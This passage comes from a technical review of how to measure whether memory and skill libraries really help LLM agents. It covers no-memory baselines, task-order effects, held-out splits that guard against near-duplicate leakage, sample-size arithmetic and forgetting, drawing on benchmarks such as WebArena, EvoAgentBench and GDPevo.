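The extra steps produced most of the improvement. Under the same conditions as the memory agents (10 steps and the full page text), the plain agent scored 41.4 percent. None of the three memory agents beat that score, even with larger token budgets. AWM and ASI ran on the same code and prompts as the plain agent, so it is a fair no-memory baseline for them. ReasoningBank ran on its own code with more random sampling, so its comparison is less exact.

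The team also shortened the pages for the memory agents, but only on the shopping site. With Gemini 3 Flash, this raised AWM from 41.2 to 43.3 percent and ASI from 44.7 to 45.6, but lowered ReasoningBank from 45.5 to 42.3. All three still scored below the plain agent's 47.8.

Poor quality control may be part of the reason. On the shopping site, about half of AWM's updates came from failed attempts that the judge had wrongly accepted. ASI's check on new functions could also let broken ones through. If a function failed at its first call but the agent finished the task by other means, ASI still stored the function. This happened in more than half of the first-call failures on that site for each of the two models examined.

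### Why ReasoningBank's original gains look different

In the original WebArena tests by Ouyang and colleagues, ReasoningBank raised scores over a no-memory baseline by 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the share of software issues resolved from 34.2 to 38.8 percent with Flash and from 54.0 to 57.4 percent with Pro. Chance is an unlikely explanation for gains in all five comparisons.

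The results differ most from the later study's on the four sites that both covered. Weighted by the number of tasks, Ouyang and colleagues' average score with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 41.8 percent without memory and 50.4 percent with ReasoningBank. In the later study, which used Gemini 3 Flash, the plain 10-step agent scored 41.4 percent and ReasoningBank 39.3 percent. The starting scores are almost equal, so the newer model seems to have had about as much room to improve.

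Other differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. ReasoningBank's code includes its own evaluation pipeline, which Hajimiri and colleagues replaced with the standard one. A different grader could change both agents' scores, though it wouldn't obviously favour the one with memory. Gemini 3 Flash may also not need the strategies that ReasoningBank stored for the older model, and may fail for other reasons.

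Ouyang and colleagues also compared memory with extra attempts, and memory helped more. On the shopping tasks, choosing the best of five attempts raised the score of the agent without memory from 39.0 to only 42.2 percent, while the agent with ReasoningBank reached 49.7 percent in a single attempt. In the later setup, however, extra steps helped more than memory. Extra attempts aren't interchangeable with extra steps, because the agent may make the same mistake in all five attempts or run out of steps at the same point each time.

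Counting only steps can miss the extra computation a memory requires. ReasoningBank reduced the average number of steps from 9.7 to 8.3 in its original test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the later study, its agent used about 38 thousand tokens on the shopping tasks themselves, compared with 46 thousand for the plain 15-step agent. But judging attempts and maintaining the memory took another 17 thousand, which brought its total to about 55 thousand.

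A benchmark's time budget can also affect how much a memory appears to help, with a large gain under a short limit and almost none under a long one. Besides the card experiment, Qin and colleagues compared agents that kept their whole session and files from task to task with agents that started afresh, giving both 30 minutes per task. Averaged over five models, the agents that kept their history led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 at the deadline. Experience helped them find a good model sooner, but the other agents nearly caught up.

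### When the tasks get easier

A running average can rise because the later tasks are easier, even if the agent learns nothing. Let bₜ be the chance that the agent would pass task *t* with an empty memory, and mₜ the amount its memory adds. The running average depends only on the sum bₜ + mₜ, so it can't separate the two. A no-memory baseline on the same tasks in the same order measures bₜ, and subtracting its score from the agent's score gives an estimate of mₜ.

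Chen and colleagues' results on AndroidWorld, another phone benchmark, show how much a control run can matter. The agent first attempted 116 tasks, then 116 variants of them with different details. EvoSkill-GUI passed 70.7 percent in the first round and 61.2 percent in the second. The agent without skills fell further, from 68.1 to 55.2 percent, so the variants were evidently harder, and EvoSkill-GUI's drop doesn't show that its memory did harm. Its lead grew from 2.6 to 6.0 points. If the rounds had come in the opposite order, an agent that learned nothing would have appeared to improve by about 13 points.

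Even the growing lead is only weak evidence of learning. It is small, at three tasks in the first round and seven in the second, and those seven are all near-duplicates of first-round tasks.

### Task order and repeated runs

Subtracting a baseline's score removes the effect of task difficulty, but not the effect of task order on what the agent learns. If the agent beats the baseline in several shuffled orders, a lucky order can't explain its lead.

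*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports such a test on 600 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen3-8B. In the original order, the learning agent scored 63.2 percent. In four shuffled orders, it scored between 57.5 and 63.8 percent, with a mean of 61.1 and a standard deviation of 3.0. A plain agent scored 56.2 percent, so the learning agent led in every order, by 1.3 to 7.7 points. The mean of the four shuffled orders has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and it would take nine orders to reduce that to one point.

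The plain agent in this comparison had the same hand-written rule against revisiting places as the learning agent. Without the rule, the learning agent scored only 57.0. If only the learning agent had had the rule, a gain that seemed to come from memory could have come from better navigation.

Grouping similar tasks can help or hurt. In *LifeMem* (2026), the learning agent scored 44.1 percent with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks came one after another and 39.6 percent when the order was random. With a DeepSeek model, the scores were 48.0 and 44.3 percent. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) found the reverse on ALFWorld, where a memory that predicts what the agent will see next was right 38.0 percent of the time with grouped tasks and 42.4 percent with shuffled ones. Without memory, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points between orders on each of the paper's six benchmarks.

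The order can also affect the final memory. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) shuffled the learning stream, froze the final memory and scored it on programming problems. Two existing memory systems gave noticeably different results from one order to the next. The test problems were the same each time, so their difficulty can't have caused the variation.

Scores still vary when the task order is fixed, because the model's output is partly random. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from output randomness for a learning agent on ALFWorld. If the two sources are independent, order accounts for nearly three quarters of the variance, so rerunning a single order several times would miss most of the uncertainty in that agent's score.

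Randomness between runs can still be large enough to reverse a comparison. On the shopping site with Qwen 3.6-27B, Hajimiri and colleagues' three runs of ASI scored 47.1, 43.9 and 40.1 percent, while their three runs of the plain agent scored 47.1, 44.4 and 46.5. A researcher who ran each agent only once could have found ASI anywhere from 2.7 points ahead to 7.0 points behind. Agents without memory also vary between runs. On the discussion forum with GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent's scores ranged from 29.2 to 38.7 percent.

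Averages also don't show how often the result on a task changes between runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, the plain agent passed 54.0 percent of the shopping tasks in at least one of its three runs but only 42.2 percent in all three, so its results varied on about one task in eight.

### Resetting the environment

An earlier task can affect a later one through the environment as well as through the agent's memory. Many WebArena tasks change a site's stored data, for example by placing an order or creating a post. If the harness doesn't restore the site afterwards, a later task may become easier or harder regardless of what the agent remembers. Restoring the environment before every task, for both the learning agent and the baseline, removes this effect.

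Files left over from earlier tasks can give a coding agent a memory that the experiment wasn't meant to test. When Qin and colleagues let agents keep their workspace, Sonnet reused its complete training code on a related forecasting task. Its first model had an error of 0.53, lower than the 0.60 that a fresh agent reached by the end. This is evidence for keeping code, but it doesn't show whether written notes help. The card experiment prevented this kind of reuse by starting every task in a fresh session.

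If a server crashes during a task, a researcher can rerun that task at any time for an agent without memory. For a learning agent, the crash also leaves a gap in the memory, and rerunning the task at the end of the stream is too late to help the tasks in between. Hajimiri and colleagues reran affected tasks before continuing the stream.

Each control tests only some of these explanations. The table lists what each control holds fixed and which explanation becomes unlikely if the gain remains.

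| Control | Held fixed | Explanation ruled out if the gain remains |
|---|---|---|
| No-memory run on the same stream | Model, tasks and their order | The later tasks were easier |
| Notes from unrelated tasks | Amount and format of the notes | Any notes would have helped as much |
| Removal of same-task or answer-bearing entries | The rest of the memory | The agent reused a stored answer or solution |
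| Split by retrieval, with the gain larger where the agent retrieved something | The completed runs | Other parts of the system, such as planning or retries, produced the gain |
| Equal budget | Tokens, steps, attempts or time | The agent had more computation |
| Several shuffled orders | The set of tasks | The order happened to suit the memory |
| Repeated runs | Tasks and their order | One run was lucky |
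| Restored environment | Files and site data at the start of each task | Earlier tasks left something useful behind |

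## How held-out task splits are built

Control runs can show that a memory caused a gain, but only on the tasks tested. To support a claim about new tasks, researchers must decide in advance which tasks the agent may learn from and which it will see only after its memory is frozen. The procedure follows standard machine learning practice, with some extra care over near-duplicates.

1. State the claim. "AWM helps with new kinds of request on a familiar website" and "AWM helps on unfamiliar websites" need different test tasks.
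2. Group the near-duplicates. Template or scenario labels are a start, but tasks from different templates can also share a solution. If task A is a near-duplicate of B, and B of C, all three belong in one group, or B could end up in training while C is in the test.
3. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test.
4. Let the agent learn on the training tasks. It may see correct answers and repeat tasks as often as it likes, because none of this counts towards the score.
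5. Use the validation tasks to choose the prompts, the retrieval settings and the version of the memory to keep.
6. Freeze the memory.
7. Run the test tasks with the frozen memory and again with an empty one, keeping everything else the same. The difference is the held-out gain.

Setting aside tasks at random can leave most test tasks with a sibling (a task built from the same template) in the training set. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks per template, and a researcher sets aside 20 percent of the tasks at random. Both siblings of a test task also land in the test set only about 4 percent of the time, so about 96 percent of test tasks have at least one sibling in training. Setting aside 20 percent of the templates instead, with all their tasks, prevents this overlap and takes no extra work.

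The test comes last because using its result to change the agent turns the test tasks into validation tasks. A team that dislikes the result, rewrites the retrieval prompt and runs the test again therefore needs new test tasks.

### Testing at checkpoints

Researchers can pause an online run at fixed points, freeze the memory, score the agent on the same held-out tasks each time and then resume. These scores show when the agent learned something and whether it later lost any of it, which a single held-out score at the end doesn't show.

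*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) formally defines held-out splits for an agent that learns in stages. The memory after each stage depends only on the previous memory and the new training batch. Each stage also has a held-out set that is never used to update the memory. The paper calls the gain on the current stage's tasks plasticity and the average change on earlier stages' tasks stability. An agent can have high plasticity and low stability, which a single final score would hide.

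*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) rates a short series of tests (before learning, straight after it, and again after a later update) as stronger evidence than a long run with one final score. It also recommends logging what happens between tests, including what the agent writes to memory, what feedback it gets and which tools or rules change. Without this log, a drop in score from one test to the next is hard to explain.

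*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 12 rounds of code repair in which families of related tasks recurred. It compared memory designs on 27 paired streams with random task orders, so that a lucky order would help both designs in a comparison. Storing skills by task family, and retrieving them only for that family, raised average performance by 0.063 over one shared memory and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than the agent that never updated.

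The agent must not write to its memory during a checkpoint, and the results must not influence the rest of the run. A researcher who publishes the best checkpoint has used the held-out tasks to choose the memory, so they need another set of tasks to score it.

### Splits by task, template, website and domain

A held-out task can be new in several ways. The table orders splits by how much they separate test tasks from training tasks.

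| What the researcher sets aside | What training and test tasks may still share | Claim that a held-out gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | Templates, websites and nearly whole solutions | The memory helps with more requests like those it learned from |
| Whole templates or scenarios | Websites, page layouts and common sub-steps | It helps with new kinds of request on a familiar site |
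| Whole websites or code repositories | The type of site or project | It helps on a new site or project of a familiar type |
| Whole domains | General habits, such as checking a form before sending it | It helps in a new field of work |

A wider split isn't always better. A company that will use an agent on a single website for years should care most about the template split. Such a company would learn very little from finding that the memory doesn't help in a new domain.

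Mind2Web has test sets at three distances. Its cross-task set contains new tasks on websites that the training set partly covers. The cross-website set moves to other sites in a familiar domain, for example from Apple to Best Buy, and the cross-domain set moves further, for example from shopping at Macy's to reading Reddit. These are the percentages of correct steps with GPT-4:

| Test set | MindAct | AWM offline | AWM online |
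|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 36.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| Cross-website | 30.1 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Cross-domain | 26.4 | 32.6 | 35.5 |

Only the offline column contains held-out scores. For new websites, Wang and colleagues gave the agent workflows from other sites in the same domain. AWM's offline lead over MindAct was 8.9 points on familiar websites and 3.6 on new ones, so much of the benefit seems to have depended on knowing the site.

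On new domains, AWM's offline lead over MindAct is 6.2 points in the table, but the text of the AWM paper gives it as 14.0 and concludes that the lead widens as the test moves further from training. The 14.0 is based on the preprint, where MindAct scored 18.6 percent. Wang and colleagues changed that score to 26.4 in the conference version but left the old margins in the text. The revised row must still contain an error, because a step counts as correct only if the agent picks the correct page element, and the row has MindAct completing 26.4 percent of steps correctly but picking the correct element on only 21.6 percent. Most likely the 26.4 is a correction and the 21.6 is left over from the preprint. If so, AWM's offline lead doesn't grow steadily with distance from training.

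MindAct also differs from AWM in more than memory, because it presents each step to the model as a multiple-choice question. Synapse, another earlier agent, is closer to AWM in design but retrieves complete training examples instead of workflows. On the cross-task set with GPT-3.5, AWM got 34.6 percent of steps right, Synapse 30.6 and MindAct 17.4. Synapse also has a memory, so its 4-point gap with AWM measures the value of workflows over examples. None of these comparisons isolates the value of having a memory, which is why step 7 of the procedure is to run the same agent without one.

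Whole-task results are even weaker evidence, because AWM's offline version completed only 4.8 percent of tasks in the cross-task set, 2.3 percent on new websites and 0.7 percent on new domains.

### Close enough to help, too distant to copy

The wider the split, the harder it is to interpret a failure. Suppose an agent learns from map searches, and its memory doesn't help when it is tested on a discussion forum. The agent may have written poor notes, or map searches may contain nothing useful for a forum. With a very narrow split, success is hard to interpret, because the agent may only have repeated a stored series of clicks.

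A good test of transfer needs test tasks for which some procedure learned in training is useful but no stored solution is enough. Most benchmarks weren't designed to include such pairs of training and test tasks. Researchers can look for them among existing tasks or write new ones.

### EvoAgentBench's graph of shared procedures

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the split in *EvoAgentBench* by searching existing tasks. Every test task must share a procedure with at least one training task, and no task may appear in both sets.

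1. They pooled 2,605 tasks from four benchmarks, covering web research, programming problems, software issues and professional work such as reports. Three models attempted each task four times without a memory.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each task, its correct answer and all the runs, then wrote short cards describing procedures. Each card records when the procedure applies, its steps, its limits and the part of a run that supports it. This produced 7,326 cards.
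3. A text-similarity measure picked out pairs of cards that might describe the same procedure. Three models judged each pair, and a human expert decided whenever they didn't all agree to merge. A shared topic was not enough for a merge. After the team dropped procedures that were too general or occurred in only one task, 170 remained.
4. The team drew a graph with a link between any two tasks that share one of these procedures. It has 1,108 tasks and 77,197 links. An algorithm then divided each domain's graph into communities, which are clusters of closely linked tasks.
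5. They selected test tasks one at a time. A task qualified only if it and every test task already chosen still shared a procedure with a training task from the same community. Tasks that the three models had found difficult had priority.

The split has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks. One of the cards comes from a programming problem about rotating a very long string. The agent's program compared every rotation in full, which gave correct answers but ran out of time on a large hidden test. The card's advice is to use a faster matching algorithm for any problem that involves rotations of long strings. This would help with other problems where comparing every rotation in full is too slow, and it doesn't include the solution to any particular problem.

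The guarantee of a shared procedure is weaker than it sounds in web research, where two tasks picked at random from the graph share a procedure 40 percent of the time, so almost any split would have given most test tasks some support. The published counts show 113 software tasks in the graph but 143 in the split, so either at least 30 came from outside the graph or one of the counts is wrong.

Gao and colleagues publish a table of who had access to what, which more benchmarks should copy. This is a condensed version:

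| Information | Benchmark's builders | Automatic memory systems | Anchor Skill | Agent during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks and grader results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs on training tasks | Yes | Their own runs | Yes | Only through its memory |
| Procedure labels of training tasks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Test tasks | Yes | Only during the test | Only during the test | Yes |
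| Correct answers to test tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
| Earlier runs on test tasks, and cards from them | Yes | No | No | No |
| Procedure labels of test tasks | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Anchor Skill is the builders' own skill library. It selects skills for each test task using the task's procedure label, so it only works on labeled tasks. It serves as a reference for how much an agent can gain from the training tasks when it receives the right skill.

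The team compared it with three automatic systems. These were ReasoningBank, Memento, which retrieves the most similar past case, and GEPA, which uses the training tasks to improve one prompt and applies it to every test task. The table gives the average score without memory over four domains and two agent programs, and the change in that average with each system.

| System | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B |
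|---|---|---|---|
| No memory (score) | 37.5 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 |
| Anchor Skill | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 |

Anchor Skill improved the score in all 24 combinations of model, program and domain, while each automatic system lowered it in at least four. The worst case was Memento on software issues with the smaller Qwen model, where success fell from 45.8 to 9.5 percent in one agent program. In the other program, the same model gained 2.9 points on the same issues, so the drop probably came more from how the first program handled the retrieved cases than from a lack of anything to transfer.

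If we treat the eight results behind each average as independent, each average gain has a standard error of just over two points. By that measure, GEPA on Gemma is the only automatic result that clearly differs from zero. Most of its gain came from software issues, and GEPA increased the number of turns by more than 40 percent in both programs, so extra computation may have contributed.

### Can test answers bias a split?

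EvoAgentBench uses the correct answers to the test tasks to decide which tasks go in the test set. This does not cause leakage for the automatic systems, because they learned only from training tasks and nothing about a scored task reached their memories before scoring. It does affect which tasks the score describes.

Selecting tasks this way makes the gains larger than they would be on ordinary tasks. Only 1,108 of the 2,605 tasks in the original pool (43 percent) were included in the graph. If a memory raised success by 7.5 points on tasks like these and had no effect on the rest, the average gain over the whole pool would be about 3 points. The split also favors difficult tasks, which leave more room for improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gains is specific to their split.

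They add that comparisons between systems are unaffected because every system faces the same tasks. I'd expect that to hold only roughly.

The split favours tasks whose solutions share a written procedure, so it suits systems that store procedures. For example, a system that remembers facts about a code repository might rank higher on a random sample of that repository's issues.

Test information influences Anchor Skill more directly. The text of its skills comes only from training tasks, but the label that selects a skill comes from an analysis of the test task's answer and past runs. A label for matching long rotated strings, for example, is itself a hint about what makes the task hard. The builders also looked at which procedures the test tasks needed when choosing which training evidence to turn into skills, so the library contains little that is irrelevant to them. Anchor Skill's gains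 show that the training tasks contain useful material, but overstate what an agent could gain from a library it had to build and search unaided.

The split also guarantees that test tasks have support, but does less to exclude copying. No step removes near-duplicate tasks or keeps all of a repository's issues on one side of the split. Two near-duplicates would share a procedure, so they would count as a valid pair. Grouping near-duplicates before step 5 would fix this. Adding test tasks with no shared procedure would also help. If memory raised scores on the supported tasks but not on these, that would be good evidence that the procedures caused the gain.

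### Planting the rules in GDPevo

In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote tasks for this purpose instead of searching for them. Their benchmark has 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five test tasks in one simulated business system, such as a medical-records database. Every group has hidden company rules that a model couldn't know beforehand. One training task might involve a rule about which sponsors have priority, and another a rule about excluding blacklisted firms. A test task needs both rules, although no training task combined them. An agent that had learned the two rules could apply them here, but copying a stored solution would fail.

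The team also isolated the learning runs from the test runs by giving each attempt its own container, which holds only files from an approved list. The agent can't read other attempts, correct answers, grader files or earlier logs. For the test, a new agent loads a skill file, which is all that carries over from the learning runs.

With correct answers to the training tasks, GPT-5.5's score on the test tasks rose from 49.4 to 64.5 percent, Claude Opus 4.8's from 50.6 to 67.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 43.6 to 48.8. GPT-5.5's test runs cost 21 percent less, so its gain didn't come from a larger budget. A model that received all the hidden rules along with the training answers scored 91.6 percent, which shows that the rules are enough to solve most of the test. GPT-5.5's gain covered about a third of the gap between its original score and that 91.6 percent.

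However, the pipeline that produced the tasks kept a group only if a trial agent started at about 40 to 60 percent and its test score rose by roughly 10 to 30 points after learning from the training answers. GPT-5.5, the model behind the pipeline's own agents, then started at 49 percent and gained 15 points, which is close to what the filter alone would produce. The benchmark can still show that one agent learns better than another, as DeepSeek's much smaller gain illustrates, but it can't measure how much agents typically gain from experience in business work.

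GDPevo also includes a small cross-domain test, using one task group each from customer management, business planning and finance. An agent was trained on each group in turn and tested on all three. Skills learned from correct answers lowered the score in five of the six cross-domain pairings, by up to 5.0 points. When the agent learned only from its own attempts and their scores, half of these pairings improved, by up to 6.5 points, and the largest drop was 1.0 point. Each group has only five test tasks, so these differences are suggestive at best.

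### ScienceBoard-VE's separate learning tasks

A simpler approach is to keep an existing benchmark as the test and write new tasks for agents to learn from. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Science CUA*, did this for ScienceBoard, a benchmark of tasks in scientific software. They checked its 169 tasks, revised 37 and removed one that needed an outside account, which left 168 for the test set. They wrote 108 learning tasks for the same six applications and called the combined benchmark ScienceBoard-VE.

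Their agent starts with a library of skills and reference notes drawn from the software's documentation. It revises the library on the learning tasks, and the team freezes it before the test. These are the average success rates over the six applications:

| Library | Grok-4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 51.4 |
| From documentation only | 44.7 | 57.2 |
| After the learning tasks | 54.6 | 65.8 |

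Of Grok's headline gain of 17.1 points, 7.2 came from reading the manuals and 9.9 from experience on the learning tasks, so only the 9.9 points reflect what the agent learned from practice.

Researchers compared each learning task with the test tasks by hand, checking the goal, starting state, required output and grading criteria, and found no duplicates. But they had deliberately used the same kinds of operation as the test and varied the objects, parameters or specific requirements. The learning set may therefore still contain near-duplicates, which differ from a test task only in their objects and parameters. The results support claims about more tasks of these kinds in the same six applications, but a claim about any other application would need a split that held out whole applications.

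### Planned reuse in AgentCL

The same tension between support and copying arises in task streams. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary streams with streams built so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. Ordinary streams do not guarantee such reuse. Across coding, research and language reasoning tasks, memory designs differed little on the ordinary streams and more clearly on the planned ones. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes reduced performance.

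Task streams with planned reuse help diagnose why a memory fails. If an agent can't reuse its work when the next task calls for it, the problem is probably the memory rather than the choice of tasks. But success on such a stream shows little about how often useful overlap occurs in real work. The amount of overlap also matters, because an agent can succeed mostly by copying if an earlier solution covers nearly all of a later task.

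### How many test tasks are enough

Separating groups properly tends to leave few test tasks, which makes the results noisy. The variance of one pass/fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent. If an agent attempts n tasks with memory and n different tasks without it, the standard error of the difference at that rate is √(2 × 0.25/n). This is 12.9 percentage points with 30 tasks in each condition and 4.3 with 267. With 30 tasks, a 25-point gain would be just under two standard errors.

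Running the same tasks in both arms usually makes the measured gain much more precise, because a hard task is hard with or without the memory. If the agent solves a share b of the tasks only with the memory and a share c only without it, the gain is b − c, and its standard error is √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n), where n is the number of tasks. If b is 15 percent and c is 5 percent, the gain is 10 points, with a standard error of 8.0 points on 30 tasks and 2.7 on 267.

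Related test tasks increase the standard error again. If five tasks depend on one company rule, an agent that learned the rule may gain on all five, so together they provide less evidence than five independent tasks would. If tasks come in groups of m and the gains on any two tasks in a group have correlation r, the variance of the average gain grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With five tasks per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The table gives standard errors in points, using the same 15 and 5 percent for the paired columns.

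| Test tasks | Different tasks in each arm | Same tasks in both arms | Same tasks, in related groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 |
| 120 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| 168 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 267 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, a test needs a standard error no larger than the gain divided by 2.8. A 10-point gain requires about 390 tasks per arm without pairing, 150 with pairing, and 330 with pairing if the tasks come in related groups of five. A 5-point gain requires roughly four times as many tasks in each case. Many published gains from memory are around 5 points, and many held-out sets have fewer than 200 tasks.

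Papers should report how many tasks changed in each direction between conditions, so that readers can calculate a paired standard error. In ScienceBoard-VE, Grok solved 78 of the 168 test tasks with the documentation library and 96 after learning (counts converted from the reported percentages). If the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the 10.7-point gain has a standard error of 5.4 points. The paired standard error is only 2.4 points if the agent gained 18 tasks and lost none, or 3.8 points if it gained 30 and lost 12. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the success rates alone.

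Rerunning the same tasks is not a substitute for having more of them. On EvoAgentBench's 86 programming problems, the smaller Qwen model scored 51.9 percent without memory over three runs, with a reported standard error of 5.2 points. The standard error would have been about 5.4 points with a single run, and 3.1 points if all 258 results had been independent. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from which problems are in the test.

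These formulas also assume a single frozen memory, so they leave out variation between learning runs and task orders. To support a claim about a learning method rather than one particular memory, researchers need to repeat the learning several times and score each resulting memory on the same held-out tasks.

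## What held-out tests have found

An agent can do worse on new tasks than on practised ones because of leakage or overfitting. Suppose an agent practises on a spreadsheet and stores the rule "write the total in cell F12". If the harness then scores the agent on the same spreadsheet, the memory already contains part of the answer, so the score overstates how well the agent would do on other spreadsheets. This fault in the evaluation is called leakage. If the harness instead scores the agent on a new spreadsheet where the total belongs in another cell, the rule may cause a failure. This low score is accurate, and the fault is in the memory, which has overfitted to the practice task. A clean held-out split prevents leakage and lets researchers measure overfitting, though it can't prevent overfitting.

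### Online and held-out gains from the same memory

Dong and colleagues measured the gains from eight memory methods, both online and on held-out tasks, using six benchmarks made up mostly of single-answer questions. Only four of the methods ran on ALFWorld, which left 44 combinations of method and benchmark with Qwen3-8B. In the online test, memory beat the no-memory baseline in 39 of the 44. On held-out tasks, the final memory beat the baseline in 18, tied in 6 and fell below it in 20.

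The table shows the change in points from the no-memory baseline on two of the benchmarks. In APIBench, the model writes a short call to a machine learning library. MMLU-Pro Engineering has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. G-Memory stores past tasks and lessons as linked graphs, and ExpeL retrieves past successes along with a short list of general rules.

| Memory | APIBench, online | APIBench, held-out | Engineering, online | Engineering, held-out |
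|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | +9.4 | −2.8 | +0.2 | +3.1 |
| G-Memory | +16.3 | −0.3 | +1.2 | +7.3 |
| ExpeL, one try | +6.1 | −1.1 | +3.3 | +8.3 |
| ExpeL, up to three tries | +17.5 | +5.5 | +16.9 | +4.2 |

On APIBench, AWM and G-Memory lost their whole online gain on the held-out tasks. There are 120 of these tasks, so AWM's 2.8-point deficit is about three tasks and G-Memory's 0.3-point deficit is less than one. These deficits are too small to show that memory did harm. The evidence is stronger that the gain fell between the online and held-out tests, by 12.2 points for AWM and 16.6 for G-Memory. Each drop has a standard error of about 6.5 points if we treat all the runs as separate samples.

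It's less clear why the gains disappeared. The no-memory agent scored 64.5 percent on the stream and 67.8 percent on the held-out tasks, so the held-out tasks weren't harder. But the held-out tasks came from the benchmark's training data, while the stream came from its test data. The stream's tasks may resemble one another more than they resemble the held-out ones, in which case earlier near-duplicates could have raised the online score. Rerunning the stream without near-duplicates would test this.

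In engineering, by contrast, the three methods that had one try per question gained more on the held-out questions than online, as we might expect if the memory improved along the way. All eight methods beat the baseline on the 96 held-out questions. However, they share one baseline score, so an unlucky baseline run would have made all of them look good.

The other held-out sets range from 24 to 280 tasks. On the smallest, ALFWorld, the agent solved 18 of the 24 tasks without memory, 17 with G-Memory and 15 with three-try ExpeL. These differences could easily be due to chance. On the largest, a set of mathematics problems, three-try ExpeL only matched the baseline, although it had gained 11.6 points online.

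### Three tries online, one try held out

The two versions of ExpeL show how much retries can add to an online score. In the three-try version, each answer is checked against the correct one, and if it is wrong, the agent reflects on it and tries again. On held-out questions, the agent gets only one try. On Engineering, the three-try version scored 13.6 points higher than the one-try version online but 4.1 points, or four questions, lower on the held-out set. Averaged over all six benchmarks, it scored 11.4 points higher online and 1.2 points higher on held-out questions.

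Guessing could produce much of the three-try version's online lead. One-try ExpeL got 46.4 percent of the Engineering questions wrong. Two more guesses on each of these, chosen from the nine remaining options, would find the right answer 2/9 of the time and raise the score by 10.3 points, even if the agent had learned nothing. If the score is used to make a claim about an agent that gets one try, the grader's verdict is therefore leaking information about the scored question into the later tries. This can happen even if the memory hasn't overfitted. On APIBench and two other benchmarks, the three-try version still led on held-out tasks, so the extra attempts may sometimes produce a better memory.

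### Backward transfer and forgetting

A held-out score can also be low because the agent learned something useful and later lost it. Dong and colleagues look for this by returning to earlier tasks with later memories. Their measure of backward transfer after *t* more updates is

BWT(t) = average over tasks τ of [Acc(x_τ; M_{τ+t}) − Acc(x_τ; M_τ)].

It is positive if later memories do better on old tasks than the original attempts did. Forgetting compares the later result with the best one so far:

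F(t) = average over tasks τ of [best Acc(x_τ; M) for any memory M from M_τ to M_{τ+t} − Acc(x_τ; M_{τ+t})].

If an agent fails a task, passes it right after the update and fails it again 50 tasks later, that task adds nothing to BWT(50), because the first and last results are the same. It does add 1 to the sum used to calculate F(50). Both measures use scores from rerunning the same tasks, not scores on held-out tasks.

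When an agent repeated a task right after updating its memory from that task, backward transfer was often below 5 points and sometimes negative. Many updates evidently stored little that the agent could use even on the same task. Over longer gaps, backward transfer fluctuated or shrank.

Forgetting generally rose with the gap, but some of that rise would occur even if the memory never changed. Qwen3-8B's output was partly random, and the best of several random results tends to beat the last one. If an agent passes a task with probability p each time, and forgetting is measured as the best of k results (including the last) minus the last, the expected forgetting is 1 − (1 − p)^k − p. At p = 0.5, that is 25 points for two results and 44 for four. Measured forgetting therefore grows with longer gaps, which include more results. On most tasks, p is further from 0.5, which makes the effect smaller.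 Rerunning the no-memory agent at the same points would measure the effect. Backward transfer doesn't have this bias, because luck is as likely to help the first result as the last.

One case suggests real forgetting. Three-try ExpeL keeps at most 20 general rules, and the Engineering stream groups questions by subject. Dong and colleagues followed one held-out question, about steam condensing in a pipe, through nine checkpoints. The agent answered it correctly at four of the first five, while the memory held between one and six rules about heat and steam. Then rules from electrical engineering replaced the last of them, and the agent got the question wrong at the last four checkpoints. The past examples it retrieved were still relevant, so the lost rules are a plausible cause. But the agent also failed at the checkpoint where it had the most heat rules, and one question is too little evidence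 to be sure. If losing the rules did cause the later failures, shuffling the subjects or keeping separate rules for each should help.

### How much of a training gain survives

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of overfitting. It compared six methods of producing a skill. One writes the skill once, and the other five revise it for up to 20 rounds of practice. All six used the same model (Qwen3-Coder-480B), agent program and task splits. No method could use the test tasks until it had chosen its final skill, so the removal of leaked answers can't explain a shortfall on the test.

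They define three quantities:

- The training gain is the success rate with the skill minus the rate without it, on the training tasks.
- The test gain is the same difference on the test tasks.
- Retention is the test gain minus the training gain, so zero means that the whole gain carried over.

On SpreadsheetBench, a method called EvoSkill raised success from 42.5 to 60.0 percent on the training tasks, but only from 27.5 to 30.0 percent on the test tasks. Its retention, the test gain minus the training gain, is 2.5 − 17.5, or −15.0 points. Attributing the full 30-point gap between the final scores to the skill would be wrong, because the test tasks were harder and half of the gap was present without any skill.

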